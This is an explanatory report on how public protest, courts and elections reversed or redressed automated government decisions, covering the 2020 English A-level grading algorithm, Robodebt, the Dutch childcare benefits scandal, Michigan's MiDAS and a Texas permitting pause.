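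The system, called STEERS, automatically approved certain stormwater notices, which cover rain running off a building site. The commission points out that these notices do not authorise anyone to operate a data centre, but Marfa Public Radio's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026) explains that a builder needs such a notice before starting work that will disturb an acre or more of land. Sam Law, who wrote the watchdogs' report, estimated that the 17 suspended approvals covered 5.2 square miles.

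People were plainly moving some of the 35 actions along. According to Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026), 11 were stormwater approvals, which the commission describes as automated. Another 14 were applications that the commission had fast-tracked or assigned to engineers, seven were certifications of emissions estimates, and three were public notices. Staff may have thought they were allowed to continue, because Abbott's order was ambiguous about whether they could keep processing applications that they could not finally approve, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026).

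STEERS also looks like ordinary filing software, and none of these accounts describes it as AI. It kept working as it had been set up to. Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026) gives Law's explanation that nobody checked the various automated systems when the pause began. Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026) reports Public Citizen's statement that it warned the commission at a public meeting on 7 October, two weeks before the shutdown.

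The episode is small, but it bears on how a backlash stops a system. A governor facing a difficult election gave a direct order, but the software kept running for a month because no one with authority over it had realised the order applied to it. Outsiders could find the approvals only because Texas publishes its permit records. Because staff had to work out which applicants were building data centres, the commission closed the portal to everyone, including companies that weren't planning one.

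The pause did not last either. Soon after the election, Abbott's office told the commission that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and reviews resumed before the findings, due on 10 December, were published (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX then received an air-pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data centre. The moratorium that Hinojosa promised cannot begin until she takes office in January.

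### What people think when they are told about government AI

If voters rarely mention government AI, that may be because they have rarely thought about it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report an experiment in Britain that tested how people respond when someone describes it to them. They recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. They matched the sample to the British population by sex, age and political affiliation, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

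Each participant read three short descriptions of a government service, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and the assessment of risk in bail decisions. Chance determined which of five versions of each they saw. In one, human officials did the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. Another described an AI system that did it faster and more cheaply. The remaining three described the same efficient AI and then added a problem:

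- The government has laid off its experts and could hardly go back to human processing (dependency).
- Officials wave the AI's decisions through, and citizens struggle to get a person to review them (contestability).
- Nobody can find out how the AI reaches its decisions (assessability).

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, on scales from 1 to 7. The description of efficient AI, which was wholly favourable, raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71 compared with the description of human officials. It also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 to about 4.5.

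Adding a problem had a much bigger effect. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 with dependency, 5.36 with contestability and 5.43 with assessability, and trust fell below its level under human officials. The share of people above the midpoint of the control scale rose from 45.4 per cent with human officials to 81.6 per cent with dependency. (The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share in the human version who wanted the state to use more AI, so one of these figures may be an error.) Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

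Wuttke and colleagues describe a danger they call "failure by success". A government automates, services improve, and people approve, so the government automates more. Approval collapses when people notice the loss of staff and the difficulty of appeals.

The experiment supports the last part of this story less firmly than its results appear to. The added paragraphs were harshly worded. One described the tax authority as "at the mercy of the AI system", and another described a reform that had become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No participants read an equally grim account of human officials who lost files and ignored appeals, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of these particular problems from dislike of bad government in general. The three problems also produced almost identical scores, which would happen if people were responding mostly to the tone. Wuttke and colleagues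 acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the panel was not a random sample of the population.

The finding about efficient AI is more convincing, because people felt a loss of control even though the description gave them nothing to be upset about. But the effect was modest, an extra third of a point on a seven-point scale, and it was measured minutes after reading. That is far from showing that people would take to the streets in protest.

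The most important part of the experiment, for a backlash, was telling people that a machine had decided, that the staff had gone and that appeals led nowhere. The Australian woman with four hours of home care gets only a letter with a number on it. If the British results carry over to real life at all, automated government could provoke a good deal of anger, but most of it depends on somebody telling people what is going on.

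### Will somebody build a movement to ban AI?

*Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunistic political force will notice the anger about AI and turn scattered demands for sensible regulation into a professional movement with the slogan "ban it". It gives three reasons. First, radical messages spread more easily than moderate ones, and "we'll stop them" is more appealing than a retraining programme. Second, many voters are already receptive: two groups in a British survey, labelled Alarmed Populists and Disengaged Traditionalists, make up 45 per cent of the population and are overwhelmingly worried about AI. Third, nobody has made a popular case for AI, so there is no good answer ready when a populist asks why companies are building something that they themselves call dangerous.

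Earlier in 2026 there was a strong reason to doubt that opposition to AI would change how Americans voted. People can feel strongly about an issue without voting on it. An editorial carried by Mint reported that around 40 per cent of American voters wanted AI banned from most industries, but that Americans ranked AI 29th out of 39 election issues.

In the November exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a crucial or major issue. This is weaker evidence against the editorial than it looks, because it is much harder for an issue to rank highly among 39 than to be rated highly by itself, and opinions about a nearby data centre are not the same as opinions about AI. Still, some of the rise in concern is surely real. The editorial had predicted that AI would move up the list, and politicians then spent the autumn making it a bigger issue.

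The prediction has been fairly accurate about opportunism. Democrats took up the issue about a year before the election and put $140 million behind it, and Abbott reversed his position within a year. The prediction has been less accurate about who would lead. *Artificial Debates* predicted a coordinated professional operation, expressly not a citizen-driven one. In Upper Sandusky, Huffman's neighbours worked with lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide coalition, and submitted their petitions on 3 August. They learned that they were 20 valid signatures short and went out to collect more with hours left before the deadline. They qualified with 229 signatures, 17 more than they needed, and won with nearly 77 per cent of the vote.

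The winners also did not ask for a ban on AI. Most of the measures applied only above a certain size, for a limited time or to a particular piece of land. The most ambitious plan in Ohio is Conserve Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment for 2027, which would prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts anywhere in the state. That would be a radical change for the industry, but it would not restrict the software that a benefits office in Columbus could use.

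If a movement against AI in general ever formed, it might oppose the use of AI to decide benefit claims. It would need a grievance about a decision made by AI, which data-centre campaigns have not supplied because they object to buildings. It would also need people who know that a machine made the decision, and so far most of those people have been the ones harmed by it.

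## When has public protest quickly reversed an algorithm's decisions?

In August 2020, school-leavers in England objected to grades that they knew an algorithm had decided. The government withdrew the grades four days after students received them.

### How the algorithm set grades

Most English pupils heading for university take A-levels at 18. The exams are graded from A* (the highest) down to E, and universities offer places on condition that applicants achieve certain grades. The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years.

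Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved (the centre assessment grade) and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests people are better at comparing pupils than at forecasting their results. For most classes it therefore ignored the teachers' grades, used a formula to work out how many of each grade a school should get, and assigned those grades in rank order.

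Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formula, which simplifies to

P = c + r × (q − p).

For any grade, P is the share of this year's pupils who should get that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's pupils who did so in recent years. The other terms adjust c for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual used national data and earlier exam results to predict grades for this year's pupils (q) and the school's past pupils (p). It multiplied the difference between q and p by r, the proportion of pupils whose earlier results it could find, using the lower of the figures for this year and for past years.

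Take a hypothetical school where none of the 60 pupils who took maths in the last three years got an A*. This year it has 20, and the teachers rank one girl first and give her an A*. Her earlier exam results put her in the top tenth of the country. In Ofqual's sample data, 36.1 per cent of such pupils got an A*. If each of her classmates has a 0.2 per cent chance of one, the prediction for the whole class is about 2 per cent. The prediction for past pupils is 0.2 per cent, and r is 0.9. The school's share of A*s is then

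0 + 0.9 × (2.0 − 0.2) ≈ 1.6 per cent.

However good the girl's earlier results, they could add only about a third of an A* to her school's total in a class of 20. That rounds to none, so she gets an A. At a school where 10 per cent of past pupils had got A*s, and everything else was the same, the share of A*s would be 11.6 per cent, so two pupils would get one, including her.

A final step moved grade boundaries to bring national totals into line, which could change the grades of pupils near a boundary. No examiner read the girl's work at any stage.

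Ofqual chose this model because it predicted results best in tests. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it was right to within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. However, an error of one grade can lose a pupil a university place. The tests were also easier than real use, because Ofqual had no teacher rankings from earlier years and instead used the order in which pupils had actually finished in 2019.

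### The exception for small classes

A school's record says little about a class of three. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each class with an average that combined this year's entries (n) with the past entries used in the formula (h):

N = 2 ÷ (1/n + 1/h).

Pupils got their teachers' grades if N was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils had an N of 12, so the teachers' grades got 30 per cent of the weight.

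Teachers graded generously, so pupils in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades had an advantage. Private schools have more small classes, and they also teach more of the subjects that few pupils take. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 8 per cent in psychology. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8 per cent of private-school entries were in such classes, compared with 5 per cent in comprehensives (state schools that do not select by ability) and 0.6 per cent in sixth-form colleges, which are often very large. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 5.4 percentage points at private schools, 2.7 at comprehensives and 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Free schools, which the state funds, also benefited, since they had an even larger share of entries in small classes than private schools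 did.

Many people concluded that the algorithm was biased against poor pupils. Ofqual disputed this, and its *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that adjustments to teachers' grades were similar across social groups. They were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. Both sides have a point, because results for poor pupils can look fair on average even when the formula treats an exceptional pupil at a weak school very unfairly. The formula had no good way to identify such pupils.

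### From results day to withdrawal

Scottish pupils got their results first, on 4 August, after their exam authority had lowered around a quarter of teachers' estimates. After protests, the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, apologised on 10 August, and the next day her government accepted the teachers' grades. Williamson called that decision unwise. On 12 August, the day before results came out in England, he promised that pupils there could appeal using a mock exam result.

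The algorithm's results came out on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 grades that teachers had submitted, most of them by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. Because most pupils take several A-levels, the share of pupils affected was higher. By Ofqual's later count, 184,406 pupils, about two-thirds, had at least one grade lowered. (Ofqual's text swaps two of the percentages in this analysis, but its tables agree with each other.) The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust and dependable".

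Pupils gathered outside the education department in London and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. Several prepared legal challenges with the help of campaign groups. On 15 August Williamson said there would be "no U-turn, no change". The same day Ofqual published its conditions for appeals based on mock exams, then suspended them within hours. On 17 August Ofqual and Williamson gave way and agreed that pupils would get the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. The same rule applied to GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, whose results were due three days later.

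The head of Ofqual, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August. Three days later the most senior official at the education department, Jonathan Slater, stood down. Williamson stayed in post until a reshuffle in September 2021. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" at the time. In October 2025 he told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the "wrong initial model" had been used and that he had considered sacking Williamson.

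Blaming the model understated ministers' responsibility. Williamson had instructed Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years, but teachers had submitted grades that would have raised the share at B or above by more than 13 percentage points. Any method that followed his instruction would have lowered many grades and disappointed many pupils, though a better one might have affected different pupils.

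It is hard to say how much the protests contributed. Ministers also faced lawsuits, angry MPs from their own party and an awkward comparison with Scotland, and they knew that millions of GCSE grades were about to go out. These pressures reinforced one another. Most depended on pupils and parents complaining loudly, but a street protest alone might well have failed.

### What the reversal cost

The share of A-level grades at A or A* was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Teachers' grades made up nearly 98 per cent of the final grades. Students kept the algorithm's grade in 15,939 cases, and in each case it was higher than the teacher's.

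Universities now had to take people they had already turned away. The national admissions service said about 15,000 applicants rejected by their first choice met their original offers under the new grades. Durham University offered some students money and a guaranteed choice of accommodation if they would wait a year. The change also delayed some vocational results, although these had never gone through the algorithm. The exam company Pearson withheld about 200,000 pupils' results the day before they were due, so that it could bring them into line with the more generous A-levels and GCSEs.

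The teachers' grades had faults too. Schools had interpreted their instructions differently, and nobody had trained teachers to apply a common standard. The reversal removed the only mechanism meant to correct for these differences, so pupils with strict teachers now competed with pupils who had generous ones.

The reversal also didn't close the gap that had angered people. In 2019 the share of entries graded A or A* was 23.8 percentage points higher at private schools than at comprehensives. The gap was 26.6 points under the algorithm and 27.7 under the final grades. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained more than private schools, but most private-school entries had already reached that level. The protesters won back their grades, which was mostly what they had asked for. Almost all of those who lost out, such as university administrators and the following year's applicants, had not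 protested.

### Boston, visas and housing

In December 2017 the school authority in Boston, Massachusetts published new school opening times, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked out with an optimisation algorithm. The authority wanted to run fewer buses and to let teenagers start later, because they lose sleep when school starts early. But some primary schools would have opened at 7.15 in the morning, and parents who had arranged their jobs around the old times were furious. The authority dropped the plan about two weeks later. The plan's defenders argued that the old timetable had favoured better-off schools, so the protest may have protected an unfair arrangement. Boston kept the same team's bus-routing software, which few parents had reason to notice and which had already taken 50 buses off the road.

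From 2015, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software to sort visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. Officials examined the red ones more closely. Critics argued that refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more refusals. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, went to court. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a judge could hear the case, without accepting that it was unlawful. The withdrawal came days before the A-level reversal but owed little to public protest. Most applicants lived abroad, could not vote in Britain and did not know which colour they had been given.

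A rebellion by Conservative MPs stopped a change to England's housing formula. In August 2020 the government proposed a new calculation of how many homes each council should plan for, which would have raised the numbers in many of the suburban and rural areas those MPs represented. The rebels numbered only a few dozen, but the government needed their votes. Some of them borrowed Johnson's phrase "mutant algorithm". In December ministers kept the previous formula and added 35 per cent to the figures for England's 20 largest cities and towns, which shifted some of the planned housing there.

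### Two recent comparisons

In the nearest cases from 2025 and 2026, the reversal was either slower or came before any system had made a decision. In September 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that people would need a digital ID to work in the country. By January the government had made the ID voluntary, according to Engadget's *UK scraps digital ID requirement for workers*, although it still plans to make checks on the right to work fully digital by 2029. Bangor University's *Mandatory digital ID cards abandoned* (2026) suggests that the scheme might have survived if people had first been able to try a voluntary version. Ministers retreated quickly, but they only had to cancel a requirement that had not started, so nobody had yet lost a job because of it.

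Australia's home-care algorithm is a closer match, because it has been deciding real cases since November 2025. Eight months of complaints produced only a partial concession, whereas English pupils got everything they wanted in four days. Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, conceded on 2 July 2026 that people would be able to overrule the algorithm, but only in extenuating circumstances. The opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock wanted a general power to override it. The Senate passed their bill, but the governing Labor party had the votes to block the bill in the lower house. According to Aged Care Guide, 21 federal politicians from several parties had signed an open letter asking for human oversight. An independent review will follow in the first half of 2027, Orange City Life reports.

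| Case | Time before the government gave way | How people learned of the decision | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | 4 days | Everyone on the same morning | Teachers' grades, already submitted |
| Boston school times | About 2 weeks | Everyone at once | The existing timetable |
| Housing formula | About 4 months | From a published proposal | The existing formula |
| Visa sorting | About 5 years | One applicant at a time, without the rating | Sorting without nationality |
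| Australian home care | 8 months, for a partial concession | One applicant at a time | No second decision on file |

### Why some reversals were so fast

The English pupils could organise quickly largely because nearly 200,000 of them got bad news on the same morning, and they already had classmates, group chats and parents in every constituency. Australian home-care applicants get their letters one by one, so no large group gets the same news on the same day. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Letters also arrived separately under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare debts people often did not owe.

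The cause was also easy to see, because everyone knew that a formula had replaced exams. Ofqual published the formula and the share of lowered grades on results day, so journalists and statisticians could explain within hours how a strong pupil had lost an A*. Pupils could also compare their official grades with the ones their teachers had given them. Without the teachers' grades, most would have assumed they had done badly. The national results would not have revealed the loss that angered them, because those results had risen slightly since 2019.

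Politicians care about 18-year-olds with university places at stake, and even more about their parents, but they cared much less about foreign visa applicants. Public sympathy does not explain everything, though, because older Australians attract sympathy too, and they vote. Their case suggests that having an alternative decision ready matters at least as much. Exam boards already held a teacher's grade for every pupil, so Ofqual could replace 280,000 lowered grades without reassessing anyone, and Boston still had its old timetable. In Australia, assessors no longer record the level of funding they would have chosen, so scrapping the tool's results would mean reassessing the applicants.

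Money probably matters as well. Raising grades cost the Treasury almost nothing at the time, and most of the burden fell on universities and later applicants, whereas each extra hour of home care has to come out of a budget. Pupils also had the advantage of a deadline, which home-care applicants lack. University places for the autumn were filling up, so promising a review in six months would in effect have meant refusing.

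Five cases cannot show which of these conditions was essential, particularly as most of them appeared together in the A-level case. Famous reversals are also a poor sample of the systems governments abandon; Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) examines many others. Still, the conditions seem to have more to do with how a government delivers its decisions than with how angry people are. A ministry that sends out results individually, gives no reasons and keeps no record of what an official would have decided is unlikely to face a revolt like the one in August 2020, even if its algorithm is worse.

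## Why has redress for automated welfare errors taken years?

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare authorities told about 433,000 people, one at a time, that they owed money. The government later admitted that the calculation had no proper legal basis. Some victims of the scheme, known as Robodebt, may wait until 2028 for full redress (correction, repayment or compensation). Dutch parents and unemployed workers in Michigan have had similar waits.

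### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australian benefits for people who are studying or out of work depend on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients declared those earnings, while employers told the tax office what they had paid over a longer period, often a year. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two and picked about 20,000 of the worst mismatches a year for an official to investigate. The official read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, asked the employer for details.

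Robodebt removed most of that work. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, later reconstructed the new procedure, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its account:

1. A computer compared the employer's figure for a past year with the income the person had declared.
2. If they differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
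3. If the person did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
4. Wherever the resulting figure was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, seize a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

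None of this was AI. The third step, known as averaging, is simple division, and it goes wrong whenever earnings are uneven.

Suppose a woman works in a warehouse from July to December. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all, and claims nothing. She then loses the job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, truthfully declaring an income of zero each time. In this simplified example, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. If her employer reports only the annual total, averaging gives

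26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

For each fortnight on benefit, the system reduces her entitlement by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to an apparent overpayment of A$5,850, which the penalty raises to A$6,435. She owes nothing, and if the employer had reported that she worked only until December, the system would have spread her wages over the 13 fortnights she worked and calculated no debt.

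A careful, honest reply could make things worse, because someone who confirmed online that A$26,000 was the correct total for the year got no warning that the system would then average it. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

People needed payslips up to five years old to disprove a debt, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Many people never saw a letter. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) describes how the government sent eight letters to Deanna Amato's old address. She first heard of her A$2,754 debt in January 2019, when she learned the government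 had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87.

### Nearly three years of denial

Before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the legislation did not allow averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* lists this internal advice, dated 18 December 2014. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that mentioned the need for a change in the law. The proposal that reached cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

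The department began with pilots in 2015, and in September 2016 it expanded from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December the press and social media were full of accounts of plainly wrong debts, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month explaining what was wrong with averaging. The harm became public about three months after the full launch, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

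Ministers insisted they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the federal judge who approved the latest settlement quotes the commission's finding that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

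When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 opinion but gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In his report that April, he accepted that the system produced accurate debts from the information available, and ministers cited the report in response to critics.

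Claimants could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, first ruled on a Robodebt in March 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. He and other members set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services complied in each case without appealing, but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore.

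In August 2018, the outside law firm Clayton Utz wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permitted, but Social Services never asked for the final version. Madeleine Masterton then challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish that she owed anything, so Human Services recalculated her debt as zero and avoided a ruling, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) also reports.

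Amato's case, which Victoria Legal Aid brought that June, ended the practice. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and eight days later, with the government's agreement, the court declared Amato's debt invalid.

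### Refunds, two settlements and an inquiry

On the day of that announcement, benefit recipients began a class action on behalf of everyone affected. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case, ministers promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund the about A$751 million they had collected from 381,000 people. They had returned A$707.9 million by the time they settled the case that November.

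The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, without any admission of liability. About 394,000 people were eligible for a share, an average of less than A$300 each. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved it in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) because he thought the claims for anything beyond refunds and interest were weak. He found little evidence that ministers and officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

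More evidence became available after Labor won the 2022 election. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the inquiry as a key election commitment. The inquiry began that August, obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and reported in July 2023. Many of those documents had not been available to the victims' lawyers in 2021. They supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and harmful, or did not care whether it was.

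Two members of the class action sought to reopen the first settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which the attorney-general called the largest class action settlement in Australian history (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal in June 2026. People whose money the government wrongly took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, and those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, relatives can also claim for their own psychiatric illness.

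In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. The government has announced law changes so that tax, income tests and compensation-recovery rules will not reduce the payments, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

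The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is the value of the false debts, less than half of which the government had collected. The government's payments to victims and their lawyers come to about A$1.34 billion before separate costs, and A$751 million of this returned money that victims had paid.

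Accountability for individuals has been slower and more limited. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, saying the royal commission had already examined their conduct (Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by misleading Social Services while the cabinet proposal was being written and Serena Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman (NACC, 2026).

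Neither will be prosecuted as a result, because key admissions they made to the NACC are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence is too weak, according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Morrison was among the other four (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The NACC cleared him and blamed his departments for his failure to spot the misleading advice (SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*). The royal commission had been harsher, finding that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt. After the NACC's report, the government said it would publish the sealed chapter that contained the referrals (Gallagher, Rowland and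 Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

### What journalists, courts and voters each achieved

By January 2017, journalists and the recipients who spoke to them had established that the debts were wrong. The scheme continued because ministers could answer them with the Ombudsman's report and the people affected had little political influence.

The prospect of a public court ruling stopped the robodebt scheme after dozens of unpublished rulings had failed to. The prime minister's office later said that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, but the court never held a contested hearing on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government conceded in a letter the week before Amato's hearing. The class action then secured the refunds.

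The conservative coalition that had introduced Robodebt won the May 2019 election, with Morrison as prime minister, while the scheme was still running. Its defeat in 2022 came too late to end the scheme or prompt the refunds. The change of government did bring about the royal commission, whose documents led to the A$475 million and the corruption findings. That is a substantial result, although Robodebt was one issue among many in 2022 and nobody knows how many votes it changed.

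### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal did involve a machine-learning model, though a repayment rule did more of the financial damage.

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the account later. For years, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000 would have to pay €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,500, a proportionate rule would require them to repay about €417 for the missing €500, but the all-or-nothing rule required them to repay the full €10,000. Some families faced demands for several years' benefits at once.

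From 2013 the tax authority also used a model that learned from past applications and scored new ones for the risk of error. An official checked applications with high scores, but Amnesty International found that the official received no explanation of the score. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority judged unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

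The model made selection unfair by exposing some foreign nationals to more checks than similar Dutch applicants. Officials, not the model, determined how much people had to repay, applying the benefits law in a way that the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld. In October 2019 the court decided that the same law allowed proportionate repayment, so parliament did not need to repeal the rule that officials and judges had been enforcing.

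Officials caused other harms without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing that the parents had done anything wrong. Officials labelled some parents as deliberate or grossly negligent debtors and refused them affordable repayment plans. They also kept relevant documents out of court files. When parents asked for their own files, some received pages almost entirely blacked out. Even without the model, a family suspected for another reason would have lost the €10,000.

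The national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo recommending compensation for the families, but her managers set it aside. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept extracting documents until a parliamentary committee held public hearings. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts.

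Mark Rutte's cabinet publicly accepted responsibility by resigning on 15 January 2021, but very few of the people responsible were removed. An election was already due in March, and Rutte's party gained a seat and remained the largest. He stayed on as caretaker prime minister and formed a new government with the same four parties a year later.

Omtzigt received more than 340,000 personal votes in that election. He left the Christian Democrats and in 2023 founded New Social Contract, a party that promised better government and stronger protection for citizens. It won 20 of the 150 seats that November and joined a four-party coalition led in parliament by Geert Wilders's radical-right party. Quarrels in the coalition and Omtzigt's poor health weakened the party. He left politics in April 2025, and his party won no seats in that October's election. It did put Palmen, who had written the neglected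 memo, in charge of redress in 2024.

That repair was still unfinished in 2026. In December 2020 the government had promised at least €30,000 to every recognised victim. Around 70,000 parents applied, far more than the government had expected, and by 2025 officials had accepted more than 40,000 of them. Officials paid the flat sum relatively quickly once they had recognised a parent, but many families had lost homes, jobs or businesses and sought more. In 2025 the government aimed to finish most of this work by the end of 2027.

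### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for unemployment benefits in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' records, sometimes by spreading a quarter's earnings over its weeks, much as Robodebt spread earnings over fortnights. Claimants received questions through online accounts that many had stopped using. If they did not answer in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud, and the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment.

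A later state review found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. Staff evidently reduced the errors, but too many remained for human oversight to be considered a success.

Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants had sued, and later refunded about $21 million. Compensation for the resulting harm took much longer. The state argued for years that the claimants had sued too late and that it could not be liable for damages for violating their constitutional rights. It lost in Michigan's Supreme Court in 2022 and agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations.

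### How the delays compare

| Case | First harm | Years to public recognition | Years to shutdown | Years to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Between 1 and 2 (press reports, December 2016) | 4 (averaging ended, 2019) | 5 for refunds, 7 for the first settlement, 11 to 13 for the second |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, in the Eindhoven case | 3 (ombudsman's report, 2017) | 5 (all-or-nothing rule ended, 2019) | 7 for most €30,000 payments, and unfinished after 12 |
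| MiDAS | 2013 | About 2 (lawsuits and press reports, 2015) | 2 (automated findings ended, 2015) | About 4 for refunds, over 10 for damages |

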